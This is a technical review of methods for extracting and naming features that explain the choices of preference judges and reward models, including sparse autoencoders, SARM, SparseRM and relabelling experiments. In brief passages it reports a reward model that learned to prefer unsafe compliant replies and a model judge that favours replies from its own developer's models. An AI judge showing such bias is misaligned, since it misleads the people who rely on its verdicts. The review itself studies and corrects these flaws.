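An analyst who extracts concepts from a preference network's last hidden layer hopes that the judge's reasons, such as hedging and concrete steps, are still separate there, and that training has discarded whatever doesn't affect the choice. Wedgwood and colleagues compared this approach with extracting features directly from embedding differences, using the same reply pairs and judges.

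### From embeddings to 32 features

The pairs came from three collections of human preferences called Community Alignment, LMArena 100k and PRISM. Wedgwood and colleagues kept the first turn of each English conversation and dropped duplicate prompts. They also removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, since a judge would choose between those replies mainly on correctness. Three models, gpt-5.1, claude-sonnet-4.5 and gemini-3-flash-preview, then judged the remaining 27,734 pairs.

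The recipe starts with the small surrogate network described earlier, which scores each reply separately. Its input joins the embeddings of the prompt, $p$, and the reply, $r$, with their entry-by-entry product and absolute difference:

$$\phi(p, r) = [\,p;\; r;\; p \odot r;\; |p - r|\,]$$

The last two parts help the network compare the reply with the prompt.

Layers of 512, 128 and 32 units reduce this input to a vector $h$, which a linear head turns into a score. Each judge has a separate network, trained so that the gap between the two replies' scores predicts that judge's choice.

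Wedgwood and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the pairs for at most 30 passes, stopping early if the loss on the held-out pairs failed to improve for five passes. The network has about 3.2 million weights but was trained on only about 22,000 pairs, so it could memorise many verdicts. To discourage this, they randomly switched off half of the hidden units at each training step and used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

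The last step extracts 32 features from the 32-unit layer using either PCA or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Wedgwood and colleagues don't state how they got one value per feature for each pair of replies. Subtracting one reply's vector from the other's would match how the network computes its score gap. They call the PCA version "supervised PCA", although the labels are used only to train the network, unlike in the statistical methods of that name.

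### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE describes each vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a larger set. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first came out in 2024, describes the standard design, as applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder computes the feature activations $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the input $x$ from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + b_d$$

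ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $d_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ adds to the rebuilt vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

The penalty pushes most activations to zero, but it also shrinks those that should be large. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input, and sets the rest to zero.

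A small example shows why this rule can produce features that are easier to name than principal components. Suppose "refuses" corresponds to the direction $u = (1, 0)$ and "hedges" to $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, which are close because refusals and hedged replies share much of their wording. Half of the pairs differ by one unit in refusal only, and the other half by one unit in hedging only. The first principal component then lies along $u + v$, with 90% of the variance, and the second lies along $u - v$. The first mixes refusing with hedging and the second contrasts them, so neither matches a single concept.

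An SAE can use both $u$ and $v$ as directions, which PCA cannot do because its components must be at right angles. For a pair that differs only in refusal, an encoder with these two directions gives activations of $u \cdot u = 1$ and $v \cdot u = 0.8$. Keeping both activations would rebuild the pair as (1.64, 0.48) instead of (1, 0). With $k = 1$, the SAE keeps only the larger activation and rebuilds the pair exactly. This advantage depends on each pair differing in only a few respects. If every pair differed in both refusal and hedging, one active feature would not be enough to describe a pair.

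For embedding differences, Wedgwood and colleagues used the same SAE design as Movva and colleagues, with 32 features and $k = 4$. The design uses BatchTopK, which keeps an average of four active features per pair across a batch. With 100 pairs in a batch, it keeps the 400 largest of 3,200 activations, so a pair that differs in many ways can have more than four active features. Activations can be negative because swapping the replies reverses every difference, so the rule presumably compares absolute values. The design is also a "Matryoshka" SAE, trained to reconstruct the input both from the first eight features alone and from all 32. This encourages the first eight to capture broad differences.

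### Five methods on the same verdicts

Wedgwood and colleagues compared five ways of getting 32 features. In one, they trained a larger SAE with 128 features on the embedding differences, then used Lasso, a regression that sets most weights to zero, to select the 32 that best predicted the judge's choices. They counted a feature as interpretable if a language model's description of it passed a statistical test on other pairs. To measure AUC, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the judge's choices from all 32 features.

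| Method | Interpretable features (of 32) | AUC, gpt-5.1 | AUC, claude-sonnet-4.5 | AUC, gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on embedding differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SAE on embedding differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger SAE with Lasso selection | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PCA on the trained layer | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| SAE on the trained layer | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

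The last three methods have a range of interpretable features because their features depend on the judge.

On embedding differences, replacing PCA with an SAE raised the number of interpretable features from 4 to 18 and lowered the AUC by only 0.01 or 0.02. With about 5,500 test pairs, an AUC in this range has a standard error of about 0.007, so some of these differences may be due to chance. On the trained layer, the SAE found 4 to 6 interpretable features, compared with 0 to 4 for PCA. Most of the loss of interpretable features therefore came from using the trained layer rather than from using PCA. The feature counts are approximate because Wedgwood and colleagues report no repeats with different random seeds.

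The paper's abstract describes SAE-based methods as competitive in predicting the judges' decisions. This is true compared with PCA on the same input, but the SAE with 18 interpretable features predicts the decisions much less well than both methods that use the trained layer.

They also report that the trained layer improves prediction by 138% for gpt-5.1. This figure compares how far each AUC is above 0.5, the value for guessing. The best method without the trained layer is 0.13 above guessing and the trained layer is 0.31 above it:

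$$\frac{0.81 - 0.50}{0.63 - 0.50} - 1 = \frac{0.31}{0.13} - 1 \approx 1.38$$

The same calculation gives about 113% for claude-sonnet-4.5 and 100% for gemini-3-flash. The AUC itself rose by almost the same amount for all three judges (0.18, 0.18 and 0.17), and the percentage is highest for gpt-5.1 mainly because its starting AUC was the lowest. The gpt-5.1 percentage is also sensitive to rounding, since AUCs that round to 0.81 and 0.63 could give any gain from about 126% to 152%.

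### What the AUC gap measures

Wedgwood and colleagues conclude from the gap that the relationship between embedding differences and verdicts is significantly nonlinear. They may be right, but the comparison changes several things at once, so the gap could have other causes.

The trained network receives the prompt's embedding, while the features extracted from embedding differences contain no direct information about the prompt. If a judge likes detail in answers to legal questions but not in answers to quick factual questions, no function of the embedding difference alone can represent both preferences unless the replies reveal the topic. This is true even if the effect of detail is linear for any given prompt.

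PCA and the SAE may also discard information that a linear model could have used, because they reduce 1,536 numbers to 32 without using the verdicts. The Lasso method uses the verdicts, but only to select from 128 features that an SAE learned without them. The trained network's 32 units are learned specifically to predict the verdicts.

An analyst could separate these explanations by fitting a series of models to the same training pairs and testing them on the same held-out pairs:

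| Model | What an improvement over the previous row would suggest |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 32 features from the embedding differences | (starting point) |
| Logistic regression on the whole embedding difference | The 32 features had lost useful information |
| The same, with the products of prompt and reply entries added | The effect of a difference depends on the prompt |
| The small network | The judge's choices depend on the inputs in ways the regressions can't represent |

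Wedgwood and colleagues mention a logistic regression on the network's own inputs, which would be close to the third model, but give no result for it. If the regression reached an AUC of 0.80, nonlinearity in the replies would explain very little of the gap. If it reached only 0.66, their interpretation would be much more convincing.

It is also unclear whether the network was trained on some of the test pairs. Wedgwood and colleagues describe an 80/20 split for training the network and an 80/20 split for the logistic regression that measures AUC, but don't say whether the splits are the same. If they made them independently, about 80% of the pairs used to measure AUC were also in the network's training data. If the network had an AUC of 0.83 on pairs it was trained on and 0.75 on new ones, for example, a test set with that mixture would give roughly 0.81. Even if the splits were the same,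 the held-out pairs were used to decide when to stop training, which could slightly inflate the AUC. Either problem would affect only the methods that use the trained layer, because the PCA and SAE on embedding differences are fitted without the verdicts.

The high AUC for PCA on the trained layer also isn't evidence about PCA, because the layer's original 32 units would have given the same AUC. Wedgwood and colleagues kept all 32 components, so PCA only shifted and rotated the vectors, and a logistic regression can undo both. The penalty on large weights in their regression makes no difference, because rotating a weight vector doesn't change its length. To learn how much the leading components contribute, an analyst would have to keep only the first one, two or four and measure the AUC each time.

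The SAE result is more informative because an SAE can lose information. Its AUC was within 0.01 of the PCA result for every judge, so allowing only some features to be active preserved the information that predicts the verdict. An SAE could easily do this if most of that information were in one direction.

### Why the trained layer resists naming

Wedgwood and colleagues don't explain why so few features from the trained layer had reliable names. The network's design suggests several reasons, but nobody has tested them on these networks.

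The score depends on the hidden layer only through its component along the head's weights, $w$, so the training loss doesn't reward the network for representing two reasons separately if they have the same effect on the score. If a judge penalises sarcasm and excessive length equally, for example, the network can represent either one with the same shift in its 32 units. A person who examines the pairs with the largest values on a feature will then find some sarcastic replies and some very long ones, and no single name will describe the feature.

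Experiments on other networks suggest that this merging can be nearly complete. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict one, two or three numbers on six datasets covering robot control, simulated driving and estimating a person's age from a photograph. By the end of training, the vectors in the last hidden layer had almost as few dimensions as the target. When the target was a single number, such as age, they lay close to a line in the direction of the head's weights. This happened only with weight decay, but a very small amount was enough. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern in layers below the last one, so moving back one layer may not recover the separate reasons.

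The network of Wedgwood and colleagues also outputs a single number and uses weight decay. Complete collapse would leave one meaningful direction, "what the judge prefers", and 31 directions with only small residual variation, which would fit the finding of 0 to 4 interpretable components. But Andriopoulos and colleagues used squared error, whereas a preference network learns from choices, and early stopping may end training before the layer has collapsed. An analyst can check for collapse by measuring how much of the layer's variance lies along $w$. If the share is close to 100%, there is no point in looking for 32 concepts in that layer.

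Without complete collapse, the size of a component can still be a poor guide to its importance. Suppose that two components have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the head gives them weights of 0.1 and 2. These numbers are invented. Principal components are uncorrelated, so each one contributes its squared weight times its variance to the variance of the score:

$$0.1^2 \times 4 = 0.04, \qquad 2^2 \times 0.25 = 1$$

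The first component accounts for 94% of the variance in the layer but only 4% of the variance in the score. The second accounts for 6% of the layer's variance and 96% of the score's. Wedgwood and colleagues kept every component, so they did not discard low-variance components like the second. But in their count of interpretable features, naming the first component counts as much as naming the second, even though only the second explains much of the judge's scoring.

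Trained networks can represent equally important properties with very different amounts of variance. In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a small network learned to classify two properties of its input, one easy to compute because it was linear in the input and one hard because it was highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new data, using a linear step from the same last hidden layer for each. The easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one for about 5%. The leading principal components showed clear groups for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one.

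The difference arose partly because the network learned the easy property first, and training on the hard property beforehand reduced the difference. It also arose partly because a network can compute a nonlinear property in several ways, which spreads the property's variance over more directions. For a preference judge, length may be easy and "answers the question the user meant to ask" hard, so a list of the largest components could be biased towards superficial properties.

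*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that SAEs also favour high-variance properties, because they minimise squared reconstruction error. In the example above, an SAE that reconstructed only the first component would recover 94% of the layer's variance but miss 96% of the variance in the score.

An analyst can avoid being misled by calculating each feature's contribution to the score, as *reward-lens* does. If $\epsilon$ is the part of a reply's vector that the SAE fails to rebuild, the score gap between replies A and B is

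$$s_A - s_B = \sum_j \big(f_j^A - f_j^B\big)\,(w \cdot d_j) \;+\; w \cdot (\epsilon_A - \epsilon_B)$$

The product $w \cdot d_j$ is how much one unit of feature $j$ adds to the score. The last term is the part of the gap that the features don't account for, and it should be reported along with them. This calculation is exact only in the last hidden layer, because later layers can compensate for or amplify a change made earlier in the network. Experiments with *reward-lens* compared the direct contribution of each part of a reward model with the change in score after swapping that part's activations between two responses. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in the Skywork reward model and −0.03 in ArmoRM, so direct contributions didn't show which parts mattered most.

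The naming test may also underrate the trained layer, because the evaluating model is given a proposed description and the two replies but not the prompt. The network receives the prompt, so a feature can represent something like "gives as much detail as this question needs". The evaluating model cannot determine which reply fits that description without the question. Some of these features might therefore pass a test that included the prompt.

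In an open-weight judge, the last layer may be too late to look for the reasons behind a verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram copied activations from one run of a judge into another to find the earliest layer at which this reliably reversed the verdict. The median was 58% of the way through the network, whereas the verdict first became readable from the activations at about 91%. Reversal was possible at an earlier layer than readout in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. This suggests that much of the decision takes place in the middle layers, though it doesn't prove that concepts are easier to name there.

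### SARM: a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model

A developer who can change the reward model can build features into it instead of extracting them afterwards. In SARM, Zhang and colleagues put an SAE in the middle of a language model and made the reward score depend only on the SAE's features.

Zhang and colleagues started with Llama 3 models and trained a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from the middle layer, using about a billion tokens of general web text and no preference data. SAEs for language models usually learn from the activations at every token, but Zhang and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence because they wanted features that describe whole passages rather than individual words.

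They then replaced all layers above the SAE with a linear head, so the score is $r = \sum_j w_j f_j$. Training on 80,000 preference pairs adjusted the head and the layers below the SAE, while the SAE's encoder stayed fixed. Unlike ArmoRM, this method needs no ratings of helpfulness or any other named quality.

The largest SARM, a 4.3-billion-parameter model built from the lower half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder version of RewardBench. GPT-4.1 as a judge scored 72.3, the Skywork reward model 71.8 and ArmoRM 66.5. These results show that a reward model with a layer of sparse features can be accurate. They don't show that the features caused the improvement, because other developers trained the competing models differently. Testing that would require a reward model with the same lower layers and training pairs but no SAE.

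Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised linear layer of the same size, and the score fell to 68.4. An SAE trained on every token scored 71.5. So the features learned from web text are useful for predicting preferences, but people may be unable to understand them.

The evidence on that point consists mainly of examples. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe features from texts that activated them. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and one with a negative weight responds to advice on unethical or illegal acts, such as stealing credit card details. Other descriptions are much vaguer, such as one that links a feature to technology, science and general advice, which would fit a large share of an assistant's replies. Another feature, labelled "ethical considerations", was also active on a sentence inviting the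 user to ask further questions. Zhang and colleagues don't test the descriptions on other texts, and they acknowledge that SAE training doesn't guarantee that features will match human concepts.

They also tested whether changing one weight would have a selective effect. They picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the responses in another dataset. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for other responses. Changing a feature's weight can affect only responses on which that feature is active, so the result shows that this feature was active mainly on the intended responses.

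Training on preferences changed the layers below the encoder, so the meaning of its features could change even though the encoder itself was fixed. A feature that responded to legal language before training could later respond to anything the lower layers had learned to represent in the same direction. This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck. GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions after this training, so they don't rely on out-of-date names, but comparing the texts that activate each feature before and after training would show how much its meaning had changed.

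The number of features also makes individual scores hard to read. The settings for the largest SARM imply 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for each response. The gap between two responses can therefore involve up to 384 features, compared with three rows in the deposit example. Far fewer active features may work almost as well. In a smaller SARM, reducing active features from 240 to 48 lowered the RewardBench 2 score only from 62.9 to 62.0.

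### SparseRM: selected features and a small head

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the language model fixed and trains only a small head. It uses sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

For each response in a preference dataset, one method takes the hidden vector $z$ at the last token of a selected layer and records which sparse autoencoder features are active. Each feature's score is the fraction of chosen responses in which it is active minus the fraction of rejected ones. A feature active in 40% of chosen responses and 15% of rejected ones scores 0.25. The method keeps the 128 features with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest.

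The head receives the dot products $z \cdot d_j$ between the hidden vector and these features' decoder directions, rather than the features' activations. This gives 256 numbers per response, which a small network with 512 hidden units turns into a score. Training penalises the network whenever the chosen response's score doesn't exceed the rejected response's by a set margin.

Liu and colleagues tested different inputs to the head on two safety datasets and one truthfulness dataset, using Gemma 2 9B. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

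| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Whole hidden vector | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The 256 selected numbers predict preferences almost exactly as well as the whole hidden vector. But random directions are only 1.4 to 2.9 points less accurate. The test sets have roughly 1,000 pairs each, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected directions represent the particular reasons behind a preference.

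Liu and colleagues found that SparseRM had a clearer advantage when used to filter training data. They had a language model generate new pairs of answers, used a reward model to discard unreliable pairs, and trained the language model on the rest. On SafeRLHF, the resulting language model scored 79.9 when SparseRM did the filtering and 78.7 when the head that used the whole hidden vector did it. On the other two datasets, SparseRM led by 0.9 and 0.3 points. The researchers attribute this to the selected directions changing less between the original data and the newly generated answers.

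To show that the features are interpretable, they looked up existing descriptions of the ten highest-ranked features on TruthfulQA and listed four that they considered relevant to judging statements. The descriptions include "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Negation or disagreement". These fit a dataset about truthfulness, but four chosen examples from 256 features don't show how many of the others have a clear meaning.

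The descriptions may not apply to the numbers that the head receives. In the earlier example, a pair that differed only in refusal had no active "hedges" feature after the SAE kept only the largest activation. Its dot product with the "hedges" direction was still 0.8, because the "refusal" and "hedges" directions overlap, and SparseRM would pass that 0.8 to the head. A description based on when a feature is active therefore doesn't describe its dot product, which is usually nonzero even when the feature is off. The head's hidden units can also combine the 256 numbers in complicated ways, so SparseRM doesn't provide a simple list of contributions as SARM does.

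### Later reward models and judges

More recent methods apply SAE features to existing reward models without rebuilding them. *SteerRM* (2026) generates pairs of responses that differ in format or style, finds the SAE features that react to the difference, and suppresses them when the reward model scores new responses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses SAE features to detect and reduce changes in preference when a text's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Both start from a problem already known to the researchers, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues attempt the harder task of discovering reasons that nobody had listed.

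Using a reward signal to find features doesn't guarantee clear ones. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the differences in average activation between the two classes of examples were small and spread over many features. The researchers interpreted two of the features that best distinguished the classes. One responded to mathematical symbols. The other responded to words such as "think" and "remember", but also to common function words, so they call its interpretation only suggestive. They don't claim that either feature causes better reasoning.

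Nobody appears to have repeated the five-way comparison on newer judges. In the closest later study, Mukherjee and Sitaram examined 64 open-weight judges and reward models. On eight preference benchmarks, 50 judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 57.7% of the time on average. Averaging over both answer orders raised this to 62.5%, and a classifier trained on the judges' internal activations reached 72.1%. The gain was largest on benchmarks where response length predicted the human label well. On two other tasks, where judges scored one answer at a time, the classifier had no advantage.

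However, the classifier learned to predict which response people preferred, while an explanation of a judge has to predict the judge's own choice, including its mistakes. Mukherjee and Sitaram also didn't count how many nameable features each extraction method found. An analyst could combine the two designs by training on an open-weight judge's verdicts, extracting features from several of its layers, and testing their names with the prompt included. That would show whether the shortage of nameable features comes from training on preferences or from looking only at the last layer of a small surrogate.

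## Naming the extracted features and measuring their effect on choices

PCA and sparse autoencoders return features without names. An analyst might know that feature 17 has a value of 2.1 for the deposit pair and −0.4 for the next pair, but not what the feature measures or whether the judge likes it. Movva et al. and Wedgwood et al. use nearly the same method to find out both. They have language models write and check a name for each feature, then use a regression to measure its effect on choices.

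### Writing a name

To name a feature, the analyst starts with the pairs on which it is strongest. Movva and colleagues sample five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's values, and Wedgwood and colleagues take the five with the largest absolute values. A language model then reads the five prompts with both replies and describes the one difference all five pairs share.

Both teams use the same instructions. The description must apply to reply A, so it sometimes has to be negative. For example, if the B replies all discuss the environment and the A replies don't, the correct description is "does not discuss the environment". The instructions also rule out comparatives and vague praise such as "is helpful".

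A second model, gpt-5-mini, then receives the description and a set of pairs that were not used to write it. For each pair, it outputs A, B or neither, depending on which reply fits the description better. If the description is right, gpt-5-mini should pick A where the feature's value is positive and B where it is negative. Suppose the first model described feature 17 as "hedges". The value for the deposit pair is positive, so gpt-5-mini should pick reply A, which hedges.

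Movva and colleagues generate five descriptions per feature from different samples of strong pairs and keep the one that does best in this check.

### Testing a name

The two teams check names on different pairs. Movva and colleagues draw 300 pairs at random from those where the feature is active, meaning its value isn't zero. They code gpt-5-mini's answers as 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither, and define the description's fidelity as the correlation between these codes and the feature's values.

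Wedgwood and colleagues run a permutation test on 100 pairs where the feature is strongly active, shuffling the feature's values among the pairs many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the shuffled values match gpt-5-mini's answers at least as well as the real values do.

Either way, an analyst with 32 features runs 32 tests. If every name were meaningless and the tests were independent, a cut-off of 0.05 would still let at least one name through 81% of the time. Both teams therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests:

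$$\frac{0.05}{32} \approx 0.0016$$

This keeps the chance of passing even one meaningless name below 5%. Choosing the best of five descriptions weakens that guarantee if the same 300 pairs were used both to choose and to test the description, as they appear to have been. At worst, the expected number of meaningless names that pass rises from 0.05 to 0.25 per dataset, which is still small.

A name can pass without being accurate, because with 300 pairs it needs a fidelity (correlation) of only about 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variance in the feature's values. Across the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features had names that passed, and the average fidelity of all 32 was 0.33. If every active value had the same size and gpt-5-mini always picked a reply, a fidelity of 0.33 would mean that it picked the right one about two-thirds of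 the time.

Testing a description only on strong examples can hide a worse problem. Suppose the description is right for 95% of the pairs in the top 5% of a feature's active range and no better than chance on the rest. It would easily pass a test on 100 strong pairs. It would usually fail on random active pairs, where its expected correlation is only about 0.11 if the strong values are three times as large as the others. An analyst who saw only the strong pairs would apply the name to a feature that measures something else 95% of the time.

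Both tests exclude pairs on which the feature is inactive. A sparse autoencoder keeps only a few features active per pair, so the "hedges" feature can be inactive even when one reply clearly hedges more. Neither test would detect this, but adding a sample of inactive pairs would show how often the feature misses the concept it is named after.

### The change in win rate

A name doesn't indicate whether a feature makes a reply more likely to win. Both teams measure this with a logistic regression for each feature:

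$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $D$ is 1 if the feature's value is positive and 0 if it is negative, and pairs with a value of zero are left out. The variable $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the replies, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The change in win rate is the difference between the predictions for $D = 1$ and $D = 0$ at the same length difference:

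$$\Delta = \sigma(\alpha + \beta + \gamma \ell) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma \ell)$$

If the intercept $\alpha$ is −0.2, the coefficient $\beta$ is 0.6 and the length difference is average ($\ell = 0$), the two predictions are $\sigma(0.4) = 0.599$ and $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.450$, so the win rate rises by 14.9 percentage points. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and reply A is longer by one standard deviation, the predictions become $\sigma(0.9)$ and $\sigma(0.3)$, and the rise is 13.7 points. The reported figure is the average of this difference over all pairs in the regression.

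The 14.9-point difference is between the case where reply A has more of the feature and the case where reply B does. It is therefore roughly twice what reply A would gain from having more of the feature in an otherwise even match.

Controlling for length matters because many features increase with it. When Movva and colleagues left out this control, they found features resembling length among the preferences. But the regression does not control for the other features. Wedgwood and colleagues say in one place that their measure holds those constant too, although their formula contains only one feature and length. If hedged replies also tend to recommend a lawyer, the change in win rate estimated for each feature will include some of the other's effect.

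### Seven datasets of human choices

Movva and colleagues applied this procedure to seven preference datasets. LMArena comes from a public website where users compare chatbots. In Community Alignment and PRISM, recruited annotators held conversations about values. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF cover helpfulness and safety. The Reddit data record which of two comments got more upvotes, and the Tulu 3 mixture is a training set for language models. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers and trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset. Each autoencoder has 32 features, of which an average of four are active per pair.

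For five of the datasets, the table gives the AUC for predicting choices with the 32 features, a regression on the whole embedding difference, and an opaque reward model trained on the full text. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

| Dataset | 32 features | Whole embedding difference | Reward model | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
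| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

Results vary widely across datasets. On LMArena, 32 features predict the choices nearly as well as the reward model, while on HH-RLHF they miss most of what can be predicted. Part of the HH-RLHF gap comes from ignoring the prompt. Adding products of prompt and reply embeddings to the regression raised its AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, but the average gain across datasets was under 0.01.

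The features also partly matched the reasons people gave. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the autoencoder never received these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. For example, one annotator preferred a cycling route because the list format made it easier to follow, and the strongest feature for that pair was about lists.

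Inactive features match a third of the explanations, which suggests that many names are broad enough to fit almost anything. The matching rules also ignored direction, so an explanation that praised a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The result is good evidence that the features cover topics annotators care about, but it doesn't show whether the estimated effects have the right sign.

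Three outside machine-learning researchers then rated the names of 47 features that predicted choices. By the median rating, all 47 names were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The researchers did not judge whether the names matched the features.

### The same feature, liked and disliked

Some of the largest effects were unsurprising. Community Alignment annotators preferred direct, practical suggestions (+36 points) and disliked prose where a list was possible (−48). Others would have been hard to guess:

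| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

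The sustainability result doesn't seem to reflect the annotators' politics, since 75% of them identify as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For example, someone who asked for formal outfits was told to rent clothes or buy them second-hand. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise the subject even when a user asks about it.

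Features from different autoencoders aren't directly comparable, so Movva and colleagues had gpt-5-mini apply the same set of general descriptions to 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Several preferences changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. Reddit users liked a critical stance that stressed negative consequences, while Community Alignment annotators disliked it. An informal tone was strongly preferred on LMArena but had the most negative effect of any tested feature on PRISM. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets, where opposite preferences may cancel out or affect the model unpredictably.

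The features that can be extracted from a dataset also depend on how its replies were generated. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models, and its features mostly concern tone, style and whether the reply engages with the question at all. For Community Alignment, one model was prompted to give four replies with diverse values, and the features mostly concern content, such as luxury, tradition or community.

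Averages can also hide disagreement within a dataset. Movva and colleagues gave each Community Alignment annotator a separate coefficient for each feature. The coefficients for using prose instead of lists varied far more than those for any other feature, with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Annotators preferred lists on average, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. Fitting only this coefficient to each annotator, using up to 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC on their other conversations by up to 1.1%.

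### Relabelling the refusals

Movva and colleagues tested the LMArena refusal feature in practice. In the pairs where it was strongest, one reply usually refused a toxic request and the other complied, and users nearly always chose the one that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the largest feature values and trained a new reward model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, on the resulting data.

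The original model had learned to prefer unsafe replies, and its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 was 8.9%, where guessing gives 25%. A fairly small set of pairs identified by one feature was enough to raise this to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark stayed within the original model's margin of error.

This is stronger evidence that the feature is useful than a fidelity score, because the researchers used the feature to predict which data would change a model's behaviour. They don't compare the pairs it selected with 1,000 pairs chosen in a simpler way, such as asking a language model to find refusals, so it is unclear whether the autoencoder is better for this job. The autoencoder did find the problem without anyone having to suspect it first. Relabelling replaces what users chose with what the developer thinks they should have chosen, so it corrects the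 training data without explaining users' choices any better.

The same reversal affects the public rankings that LMArena calculates from these choices. It changed the Elo ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 112.

### Starting from names instead

Other methods produce the names before any features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) prompts a language model with individual preference pairs to propose principles that might explain the choices, then groups and ranks those principles. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their own method with the top ten from *Inverse Constitutional AI* on each of five datasets. With length held fixed, 43 of their 50 features predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for *Inverse Constitutional AI*. In a regression that included both sets, the counts were 34 and 21. The prompting method produced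 broader principles, such as answering the question with specifics, and missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe replies. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, it had eight predictive features in the joint regression against four for the other method, so an analyst could reasonably run both.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, name the dimensions first and then fit a direction in the embeddings to each one. A language model gives reasons for choosing either option in many pairs and condenses those reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. It then compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction that best predicts the results of these comparisons. People can then read and edit what the preference model has inferred about them. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, a preference model restricted to these directions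 predicted new choices better than one restricted to random directions.

This order avoids having to guess what an unnamed feature means, but the named features may cover only a small part of how the options differ. For moral dilemmas, films and wines, the named directions captured 14–17% of the variance between options. For replies from language models, 15 directions captured only 6%, about a seventh of what the same number of principal components would capture. A difference can account for much of the variance without affecting anyone's choice, but with so little variance captured, people may well be choosing for reasons that the language model didn't name.

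### How three judges differed from people

Wedgwood and colleagues used the 18 named features from their autoencoder on embedding differences to compare three model judges (gpt-5.1, claude-sonnet-4.5 and gemini-3-flash-preview) with the human annotators of the same pairs. The models agreed with the annotators on 68% to 70.5% of pairs and with one another on about 82%. The table lists the differences they quantify. The last two rows come from the legal-advice forum on Reddit, where gpt-5.1 was the only model judge.

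| Property of the reply | Judge | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| fulfils a potentially sensitive request | claude-sonnet-4.5 | about 4 points lower |
| fulfils an inappropriate or harmful request | claude-sonnet-4.5, gpt-5.1 | about 6 points lower |
| stresses growth and resilience over emotions and empathy | all three | at least 7 points lower |
| comes from an OpenAI model | gpt-5.1 | chosen 12 points more often |
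| gives specific advice beyond "contact the police" | gpt-5.1 | about 16 points higher |
| clarifies facts or formal processes, not lawsuits or surveillance | gpt-5.1 | about 16 points higher |

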